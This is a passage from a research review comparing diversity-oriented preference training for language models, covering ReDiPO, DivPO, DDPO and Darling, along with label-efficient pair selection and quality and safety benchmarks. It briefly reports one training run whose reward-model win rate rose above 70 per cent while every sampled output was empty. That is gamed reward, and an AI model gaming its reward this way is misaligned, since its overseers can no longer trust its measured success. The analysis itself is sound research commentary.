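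The sweep cannot separate the two effects, because that would require changing ε while holding the number of pairs and training steps fixed. If every run made a single pass, training at ε = 6 took about 640 steps with α = 0.10 and about 3,200 with α = 0.50. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the smaller share makes the training set too noisy and the larger one dilutes it with pairs that barely differ in diversity. The only sign of dilution is the drop from 7.43 to 7.23 at ε = 6, which is well within the uncertainty of about 0.5 on each score.

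The choice of α = 0.25 and ε = 6 is therefore reasonable but not clearly better than most of the alternatives. A band of 1 with half of each prompt's pairs gave 7.17 on distinct_k and 7.081 on MTBench, and the two responses in each pair were closer in quality. Every setting tested gave more variety than the instruct model, and even the weakest raised distinct_k by 0.73.

### Equal budgets for the baselines

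Training on more pairs, or for longer, may by itself change a method's results. So when Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with DPO and their own version of DivPO, they trained every baseline for as many steps as ReDiPO on the same model. They also limited each baseline to N pairs in total, where N was the smallest number of pairs that any of the methods produced.

For DPO, they kept the quarter of each prompt's pairs with the widest reward gaps, then pooled the remaining pairs from all prompts and took the N with the widest gaps. This favours prompts with widely spread rewards, including those where a single broken response scores far below the rest. For DivPO, they ranked pairs by negative per-token log-probability and kept at most N. Lanchantin and colleagues' version of DivPO has no such ranking, because it adds every prompt's pair to the dataset.

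Ranking pairs by improbability across all prompts can distort the selection, because the score depends on the kind of text as well as on how unusual an answer is. An ordinary sentence in a story may be less predictable, token by token, than a rare answer to a short factual question. Suppose the chosen stories score about 1.5 and the chosen answers about combat sports score 0.4. With a global limit on the number of pairs, stories would take up the places and leave out the prompts to which the model gives its most predictable answers, which may well be where variety has narrowed most.

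Whether this happened depends on the value of N, which Samuel and colleagues do not give. There are two plausible cases:

- If their DivPO made one pair per prompt, it had at most about 5,500 pairs and probably set N itself. The ranking then removed nothing. But Qwen's 1,949 steps would have taken the DivPO model through the same pairs nearly six times, while ReDiPO saw 31,185 pairs once. The baselines would have had equal training time but less than a fifth of the data.
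- If ReDiPO had the fewest pairs, all the methods could have made one pass through equally large datasets. DivPO must then have drawn several pairs from each prompt, unlike the original, and the ranking may have removed many of them.

Either way, the result is not a direct replication of DivPO. The difference may be part of why it failed to raise distinct_k in this comparison, though no experiment tests that. The instructions in the *ReDiPO* repository don't settle the question, because they list no setting for N and no command for building the baseline datasets. They do document a command for selecting ReDiPO's pairs, with settings for ε and for one of three selection modes.

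Even when training runs are equal, the models compared may also come from different points in their runs, because Samuel and colleagues picked the checkpoint from each run with the highest average marginal diversity on 100 validation prompts. A checkpoint qualified only if its average reward was at most 6 below the instruct model's and its share of safe responses was at most 0.15 below.

The comparison with DDPO used a separate set of 5,500 story prompts, and both methods again trained for the same number of steps. DDPO trained on the human stories written for those prompts, while ReDiPO generated and filtered its own responses. Any difference in the results may therefore come from the training texts as much as from the method.

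### Choosing pairs when labels are expensive

Outside research on variety, the cost of labels usually limits the number of pairs. A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgements wants the pairs that improve the model most. Two studies from 2026 examine how to choose them, and both measure success by response quality rather than variety.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with a form of active preference learning, in which the model's own uncertainty guides the selection. They trained the models with online DPO. The active method first kept the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward (the absolute DPO margin). The random method drew pairs uniformly from the same kind of pool. A judge then labelled the selected pairs, with the same number of labels for both methods.

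The experiments covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge, each with three random seeds. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Random choice had a higher average win rate against the starting model than active selection in 17 combinations, sometimes by a wide margin. When GPT-5-mini judged Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, the win rate was 85 per cent with random pairs and 66 per cent with active selection. Qwen2.5-7B won 53 to 58 per cent of comparisons with random pairs, depending on the judge, but only 49 to 52 per cent with active selection, which is barely an improvement on the starting model. Active selection also took 20 times as long per training cycle (181 seconds against 9).

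Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are informative enough for a random sample to work well. Random sampling may also work well because choosing pairs with large margins can use up labels on comparisons that the model already gets right. If the model already favours one response by a margin of 2 and the judge agrees, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is only 0.12, so the label changes the model little.

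Active selection sometimes prevented a collapse in general ability. On the harmlessness task with the weakest judge, Gemma-2B lost 12 points of accuracy on standard benchmarks with random pairs but only 0.4 with active selection. Oh and colleagues see a possible role for it in fragile training runs. However, when Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with the same judge, it lost 9 points with active selection and gained 1 with random pairs. With three seeds, a single failed run can produce averages like these, so the evidence for a protective effect is weak.

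Win rates can be a misleading measure of success, because a model's win rate can rise while its responses lose all variety. In one failed run, Gemma-2B's responses became shorter until all 16 sampled outputs were empty, yet its win rate, as judged by the reward model, rose above 70 per cent.

The success of random choice here does not contradict ReDiPO's ablation with random pairs. Oh and colleagues used a judge to decide which response won, however the pair was selected, whereas random pairing in ReDiPO also removed the preference for the more unusual response. Oh and colleagues say they did not test diversity-based selection.

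### A design for informative comparisons

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the low cost of generating responses compared with labelling them. They propose generating a large pool and choosing which pairs to label before any labels exist. A *design* $D$ gives each possible pair a probability, and the developer draws $n$ pairs from it. Under their assumptions, and with enough labels, the DPO-trained policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

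$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the selected comparisons provide about each direction in which the model's parameters could change. The matrix $I$ measures how much an error in each direction would alter the policy's output, and † denotes a generalised inverse. The expression is large when the comparisons provide little information about a direction that matters to the output. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no other method of learning from the same comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor, on average over the possible true rewards.

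When each answer has its own parameter, the trace reduces, apart from a constant, to

$$\sum_{i<j} \pi_i\,\pi_j\,R_{ij},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and $R_{ij}$ is small if many comparisons connect answers $i$ and $j$, directly or through other answers. Suppose a model gives each of two ghost stories 49 per cent of the time and each of two rarer stories 1 per cent of the time. Three designs divide the labels as follows:

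| Design | Ghost against ghost (%) | Ghost against rare (%) | Rare against rare (%) | Value of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw answers by their probability | 94 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Draw all pairs equally often | 17 | 67 | 17 | 0.78 |
| Minimise the sum | 67 | 30 | 3 | 0.44 |

Uniform sampling needs about 1.8 times as many labels as the best design to reach the same bound, and sampling by probability needs 2.1 times as many. Sampling by probability uses nearly all its labels on the two ghosts and leaves the value of the rare stories uncertain. It resembles the common practice of sampling two responses from the model and comparing them.

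The best design depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before training, so Han and colleagues use the reference model instead. In simulations that satisfied their assumptions, this did almost as well as the best design. Uniform sampling needed more labels, and sampling by probability did poorly.

Their tests on language models are less informative about how the optimised design compares with random choice. With GPT-2 Large and a budget of 175 comparisons of film reviews, the design gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. With Pythia-2.8B and about half of 160,800 existing preference pairs, it gave higher win rates. But the alternatives were the first 175 comparisons in the pool, two arbitrary responses to each prompt, or an arbitrary subset of the existing pairs. Han and colleagues do not describe any of these as a random draw, so the order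 of the data may have contributed to the difference.

A more efficient design would not by itself keep answers varied, because it helps the model approach the optimum of the usual RLHF objective, which can be narrow. The sum also weights each answer by its probability, so an idea the model almost never produces has little effect on the choice of pairs.

The proof assumes that the pool contains responses varied enough for the model to tell them apart. If the pool contains only near-copies, labelling more pairs provides little new information.

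## Whether instruction-following survives

Varied answers are of little use if they ignore what the user asked for. Samuel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether models still follow instructions after diversity training. They trained the same three instruct models with DPO, DivPO and ReDiPO, compared ReDiPO with DDPO on one of them, and tested the trained models for quality and safety as well as variety.

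### Four tests and what they miss

- *IFEval* has about 500 prompts with checkable requirements, such as replying only in JSON. The score is the share of prompts for which the response meets every requirement, so meeting two out of three counts as a failure.
- *MTBench* has 80 multi-turn questions on writing, role play, reasoning, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. GPT-5.4 mini rates the responses from 1 to 10.
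- *Arena-Hard* has 500 difficult requests from real users. GPT-5.4 mini compares each response with one from GPT-4o, and a higher score means that the tested model does better in these comparisons.
- *HarmBench* consists of harmful requests, for example for help with cybercrime or misinformation. A classifier decides whether the model carried out each one, so a lower score is better. Samuel and colleagues used only plain requests, without any attempt to trick the model.

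Of the three quality tests, only IFEval strictly measures instruction-following, though a dull or false response can pass if its format is right. The other two use a judge, which may overlook a missed requirement if the response reads well.

The quality tests and the variety test also sample the model differently. For NoveltyBench, the model writes ten responses at a temperature of 1.0. For IFEval, Arena-Hard and HarmBench, it writes one response by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. MTBench also uses one response per question, but at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. The quality scores therefore mostly reflect the model's typical answers, not the unusual ones that diversity training adds.

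Suppose a model's typical answer to a prompt meets every requirement but has a probability of 30 per cent, and its other answers meet them all 70 per cent of the time. If greedy decoding produces the typical answer, the model passes. A user who samples at a temperature of 1.0 gets an answer that meets the requirements only 79 per cent of the time. A model could therefore become less reliable when sampled without any change in its IFEval score.

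### ReDiPO, DivPO and ordinary DPO

All scores except distinct_k and MTBench are percentages. The margins are half the width of a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Model | Training | distinct_k | MTBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Instruct model | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 81.7 ± 3.2 | 28.8 ± 2.4 | 4.2 ± 2.5 |
| | DPO | 2.56 ± 0.35 | 7.11 ± 0.36 | 81.3 ± 3.3 | 28.2 ± 2.0 | 6.3 ± 2.9 |
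| | DivPO | 2.57 ± 0.34 | 7.28 ± 0.35 | 83.2 ± 3.2 | 28.2 ± 2.0 | 5.0 ± 2.7 |
| | ReDiPO | 6.00 ± 0.50 | 7.04 ± 0.35 | 81.2 ± 3.1 | 28.5 ± 2.1 | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Instruct model | 5.57 ± 0.58 | 6.92 ± 0.36 | 82.3 ± 3.3 | 14.0 ± 1.6 | 10.4 ± 3.7 |
| | DPO | 5.17 ± 0.58 | 6.70 ± 0.37 | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 14.0 ± 1.5 | 9.2 ± 3.5 |
| | DivPO | 5.23 ± 0.53 | 7.06 ± 0.33 | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 12.8 ± 1.6 | 9.2 ± 3.8 |
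| | ReDiPO | 7.43 ± 0.47 | 6.96 ± 0.35 | 84.3 ± 3.0 | 14.0 ± 1.5 | 8.3 ± 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Instruct model | 5.16 ± 0.55 | 6.48 ± 0.37 | 74.3 ± 3.7 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 22.5 ± 5.2 |
| | DPO | 3.67 ± 0.50 | 6.46 ± 0.36 | 64.5 ± 4.1 | 18.3 ± 1.4 | 36.7 ± 6.1 |
| | DivPO | 4.97 ± 0.55 | 6.08 ± 0.42 | 60.4 ± 4.1 | 18.1 ± 1.3 | 25.0 ± 5.4 |
| | ReDiPO | 7.42 ± 0.52 | 6.59 ± 0.34 | 68.4 ± 4.1 | 18.6 ± 1.4 | 19.2 ± 5.0 |

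ReDiPO's gains in variety are far larger than the margins on all three models. DivPO left Qwen's variety unchanged and lowered the other two models' scores by amounts well within the margins.

The margins come from resampling the test prompts 1,000 times, so they account for variation in the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. Each row describes a single run, and a second run with a different random seed might change any of these scores. This matters little for the gain of 3.44 in distinct_k, but a good deal for the small changes in quality.

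Samuel and colleagues write in their abstract that ReDiPO's gains "largely maintain" performance on MTBench, IFEval and Arena-Hard. The clearest exception is LLaMA's IFEval score, which fell from 74.3 to 68.4 per cent, or about 30 more failures in 500 prompts. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the difference would have a margin of error of 5.5 points, so the 5.9-point fall is probably real. The paper discusses the stable or improved IFEval scores of Qwen and OLMo but not this fall.

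The push for variety may not be the main cause, because LLaMA lost even more with ordinary DPO (9.8 points) and with DivPO (13.9 points). All three methods used the same prompts, which covered open questions, brainstorming and creative writing. Such prompts probably contain few exact requirements, so training on them could make a model worse at following format instructions, whichever pairing rule is used. DivPO also lengthened LLaMA's IFEval responses from 264 to 411 words on average, which could break length limits. But length cannot explain the loss under DPO, because those responses averaged 269 words.

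The other notable drop was in Qwen's MTBench score, which fell from 7.45 to 7.04. This difference has a margin of about 0.47, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight gain to a loss of almost 0.9. DPO and DivPO also lowered the score. In the separate comparison with DDPO, Samuel and colleagues trained Qwen with ReDiPO on story prompts. That model scored 7.38 on MTBench with a distinct_k of 5.88, so a large gain in variety does not require a drop in MTBench score as large as the first model's.

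Arena-Hard scores stayed within 0.7 points of the instruct model's, but this is weak evidence that OLMo kept its quality. OLMo's base model scored 14.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, slightly above the instruct model's 14.0, although it met the requirements of only 23 per cent of IFEval prompts. A test that cannot separate those two models is unlikely to detect a modest loss from ReDiPO. Arena-Hard is more informative for Qwen and LLaMA, whose instruct models beat their base models by 9 and 6 points.

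ReDiPO shortened OLMo's average response from 342 to 248 words on MTBench and from 190 to 121 on IFEval. The scores don't measure this change, so they don't show whether users would welcome the shorter answers or miss the detail.

### Fewer harmful responses, but small numbers

ReDiPO had the lowest HarmBench score on all three models. The published rates are all consistent with a test of 240 requests. If that was the test size, ReDiPO gave 3 fewer harmful responses than the instruct model for Qwen, 5 fewer for OLMo and 8 fewer for LLaMA.

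Samuel and colleagues also count the requests on which training changed the outcome, either for the worse (a safe response became harmful) or for the better (a harmful response became safe):

| Training | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 worse, 2 better | 4 worse, 3 better | 40 worse, 4 better |
| DivPO | 1 worse, 1 better | 4 worse, 6 better | 23 worse, 17 better |
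| ReDiPO | 1 worse, 4 better | 4 worse, 9 better | 7 worse, 15 better |

None of ReDiPO's three improvements is statistically significant alone. Together they include 28 changes for the better and 12 for the worse (sign test, p ≈ 0.02). This p-value overstates the certainty, because the same requests were used for each model. The evidence that ReDiPO did not make these models less safe is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer. The harm from DPO on LLaMA, with 40 changes for the worse and 4 for the better, is much too large to be due to chance in the choice of requests.

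The counts do not fully match the rates. The counts imply 12 harmful responses for Qwen with DPO, while the published rate implies 15. The discrepancies are small and do not affect ReDiPO's figures.

Samuel and colleagues attribute the lower scores to preserved refusals, but their examples show new refusals. When asked for an article that plays down foreign intervention in the Syrian civil war, Qwen's instruct model and its DPO and DivPO versions all wrote it. The ReDiPO version declined and offered background on the conflict instead. Such refusals improve a model's HarmBench result, but none of the tests directly measures whether the model has also started to refuse harmless requests.

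### DDPO on human stories

Samuel and colleagues compared DDPO with ReDiPO on Qwen, using the separate set of 5,500 story prompts. The instruct and base models appear here for comparison.

| Measure | Instruct model | ReDiPO | DDPO | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distinct_k | 2.56 ± 0.39 | 5.88 ± 0.42 | 6.83 ± 0.53 | 8.78 ± 0.30 |
| MTBench | 7.45 ± 0.32 | 7.38 ± 0.34 | 5.29 ± 0.50 | 5.48 ± 0.48 |
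| IFEval (%) | 81.7 ± 3.2 | 81.7 ± 3.3 | 56.6 ± 4.3 | 34.9 ± 4.0 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 28.8 ± 2.4 | 28.7 ± 2.1 | 19.8 ± 1.5 | 19.5 ± 1.5 |
| HarmBench (%) | 4.2 ± 2.5 | 7.5 ± 3.1 | 29.6 ± 5.8 | 41.3 ± 6.3 |

DDPO gave about one more distinct answer per ten than ReDiPO, but it lost much more instruction-following ability and safety. The DDPO model did no better than the base model on MTBench and Arena-Hard, and on IFEval it lost more than half of the instruct model's gain over the base model. It also carried out about seven times as many harmful requests as the instruct model.

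These losses are too large to dismiss as noise, but DDPO's weights may not have caused them. The human stories are long pieces of fiction, unlike an assistant's replies, so training on them could by itself make the model behave less like an assistant. Training with ordinary DPO on the same stories would separate the two causes, but Samuel and colleagues report no such run. Chung and colleagues compared DDPO with DPO on human stories, but they tested only story writing. They also fine-tuned their models on the stories before preference training, and Samuel and colleagues do not say whether they did the same.

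A low IFEval score matters a great deal for a general assistant, but less for the use Chung and colleagues had in mind, because a model that only writes stories rarely has to reply in JSON.

On the second set of prompts, ReDiPO kept the three quality scores almost unchanged, but its HarmBench score rose from 4.2 to 7.5 per cent. The margin of error on that rise is about 4 points, so it could be due to chance. Still, the claim that ReDiPO lowers the rate of harmful responses is based on the first set of prompts and did not hold on the second.

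### DivPO against reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues measured quality as well as variety when they compared DivPO with GRPO and Darling. They also tested GRPO-Unlikeliness, a version of GRPO that gives improbable responses a higher reward. They used the same starting model as the original DivPO experiment on general instructions and also took their prompts from WildChat.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing (%) | EQ-Bench (Elo) | distinct_k | Distinct 4-grams (%) |
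|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 | 5.28 | 93.9 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 | 2.08 | 92.8 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 45.6 | 59.5 | 724 | 3.53 | 93.2 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 639 | 4.34 | 94.1 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 | 5.49 | 96.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench, which here tests creative writing, and GPT-4o judged the other two quality tests. The last column measures how many of the *4-grams* (runs of four words) in a model's responses are different, adjusted for length.

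DivPO kept more variety than GRPO and GRPO-Unlikeliness but gained less in quality. Its AlpacaEval win rate was still nearly 12 points above the instruct model's. Darling did better than DivPO on every measure. The table gives no error margins, though, so the difference of 0.21 between Darling and the instruct model on distinct_k is hardly evidence of a gain.

In this comparison, DivPO both changes the preference pairs and trains with DPO rather than GRPO. Without an ordinary DPO run, we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The tests also rely on language models as judges, without a programmatic check like IFEval, so they might miss a model becoming less careful about exact requirements while learning a style the judges favour.

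Li and colleagues repeated the comparison of GRPO and Darling on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct but did not run DivPO on it. The larger model started with much less variety, at 2.95 distinct answers compared with 5.28 for the 8B model. GRPO reduced this only to 2.31, while Darling raised it to 4.26. How much variety training can remove or restore therefore differs a good deal between models, and results from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters may not carry over to larger ones.

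Other reinforcement-learning studies don't provide a direct comparison. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests its method against PPO, GRPO and two diversity-aware versions of GRPO, but not against DivPO or DDPO. *Creative Priming* includes a baseline called DGRPO, which borrows the idea behind DDPO but samples its own responses and trains with GRPO, so the DGRPO results do not measure DDPO itself.

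### Why the results for DivPO disagree

Lanchantin and colleagues advertise a 46 per cent increase in diversity on general instructions, while Samuel and colleagues report changes of 0, −6 and −4 per cent. Most of this contrast comes from the choice of yardstick. The first figure compares DivPO with ordinary DPO, and the others compare it with the instruct model. Both papers contain the numbers for both comparisons:

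| Study and model | Measure | DivPO against the instruct model | DivPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, LLaMA (ρ = 0.4) | Unique words | +4% | +46% |
| Samuel and colleagues, LLaMA | distinct_k | −4% | +35% |
| Samuel and colleagues, OLMo | distinct_k | −6% | +1% |
| Samuel and colleagues, Qwen | distinct_k | 0% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, LLaMA | distinct_k | −18% | Not tested |

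The two papers report largely similar results on LLaMA. DPO removed much of the model's variety, and DivPO prevented most of that loss but added little variety beyond the instruct model's. When Samuel and colleagues asked for one style of combat sport, the DPO model gave boxing all ten times. The DivPO model gave boxing eight times, judo once and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once, about the same spread as the instruct model. Even in the original experiment, DivPO produced fewer unique words than the instruct model at thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

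*The measure of variety* probably explains some of the remaining difference. In Li and colleagues' results, the same DivPO model scored slightly above the instruct model on distinct 4-grams but 18 per cent below it on distinct answers. The 4-gram score was already near its maximum. But the contrast also fits the way DivPO picks its pairs, since a probability score can reward new wording even when the idea is not new.

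The choice of training prompts cannot explain why DivPO failed to exceed the instruct model. Samuel and colleagues used Dolly prompts instead of WildChat, but Li and colleagues kept WildChat and saw a larger fall. The similarity between training and test requests may matter more. DivPO clearly exceeded its starting point on personas and story keywords when Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same narrow kind of request, but variety stayed about the same when Deshpande and colleagues trained it on stories and tested it on personas.

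*The starting model* is the same LLaMA in all three studies, so it cannot explain why their LLaMA results differ. It may explain the results for Qwen and OLMo. Ordinary DPO left Qwen's distinct_k at 2.56 and lowered OLMo's by only 0.40, so DivPO had little loss to prevent. Qwen's own responses were also so similar that a pool of them would contain few unusual ideas for DivPO to promote. This second explanation is an inference that assumes DivPO chose among the instruct model's responses. Samuel and colleagues do not specify whether the candidates also included rewritten base responses.

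*LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Samuel and colleagues used it for all their training and list it as a limitation. But with the same LoRA settings, ReDiPO more than doubled Qwen's variety and DPO cut LLaMA's by 29 per cent. LoRA can evidently produce large changes in both directions, so it is unlikely to have limited DivPO's results, though full fine-tuning might change the size of the effects.

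The papers disagree more seriously about quality. In the original experiment, DivPO raised LLaMA's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval by 19 points, and Li and colleagues also found a large gain. In the re-implementation, LLaMA's scores fell on MTBench, IFEval and Arena-Hard. Ordinary DPO also failed to improve any of the three models on any of these tests. The benchmarks differ, so the results can't be compared directly. The *ReDiPO* repository lists AlpacaEval among its evaluations, but the paper gives no AlpacaEval scores. Even so, DPO brought none of its usual benefit, so something in the shared training set-up probably suits it poorly.

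One possible explanation is that checkpoints were chosen for marginal diversity, subject to a minimum reward. If DPO gradually improves a model while narrowing its responses, this rule tends to select an early checkpoint, before most of the improvement. If a method gains variety by losing quality, the rule tends to select a checkpoint near the minimum reward. ReDiPO also has an advantage because it trains on the same score used to select its checkpoint. NoveltyBench uses a different measure, so the rule cannot have produced ReDiPO's gain on its own, but it may have made the baselines look worse on quality.

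Another possible explanation is the changed selection of pairs. Besides limiting the total number of pairs, Samuel and colleagues describe dividing the candidate responses into high-reward and low-reward groups. If every response went into one of the two groups, this would resemble a threshold of 0.5, the setting at which Lanchantin and colleagues saw quality fall and responses grow much longer. LLaMA shows that pattern in the re-implementation, where its MTBench responses grew from 288 to 396 words and its score fell. Qwen and OLMo do not, and no experiment varies the threshold in this version, so the explanation remains a guess.

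However, altered selection need not be the reason DivPO failed to raise distinct_k above the instruct model. In the Darling paper, which Lanchantin also co-wrote, DivPO lost more variety relative to the instruct model than it did in the re-implementation.
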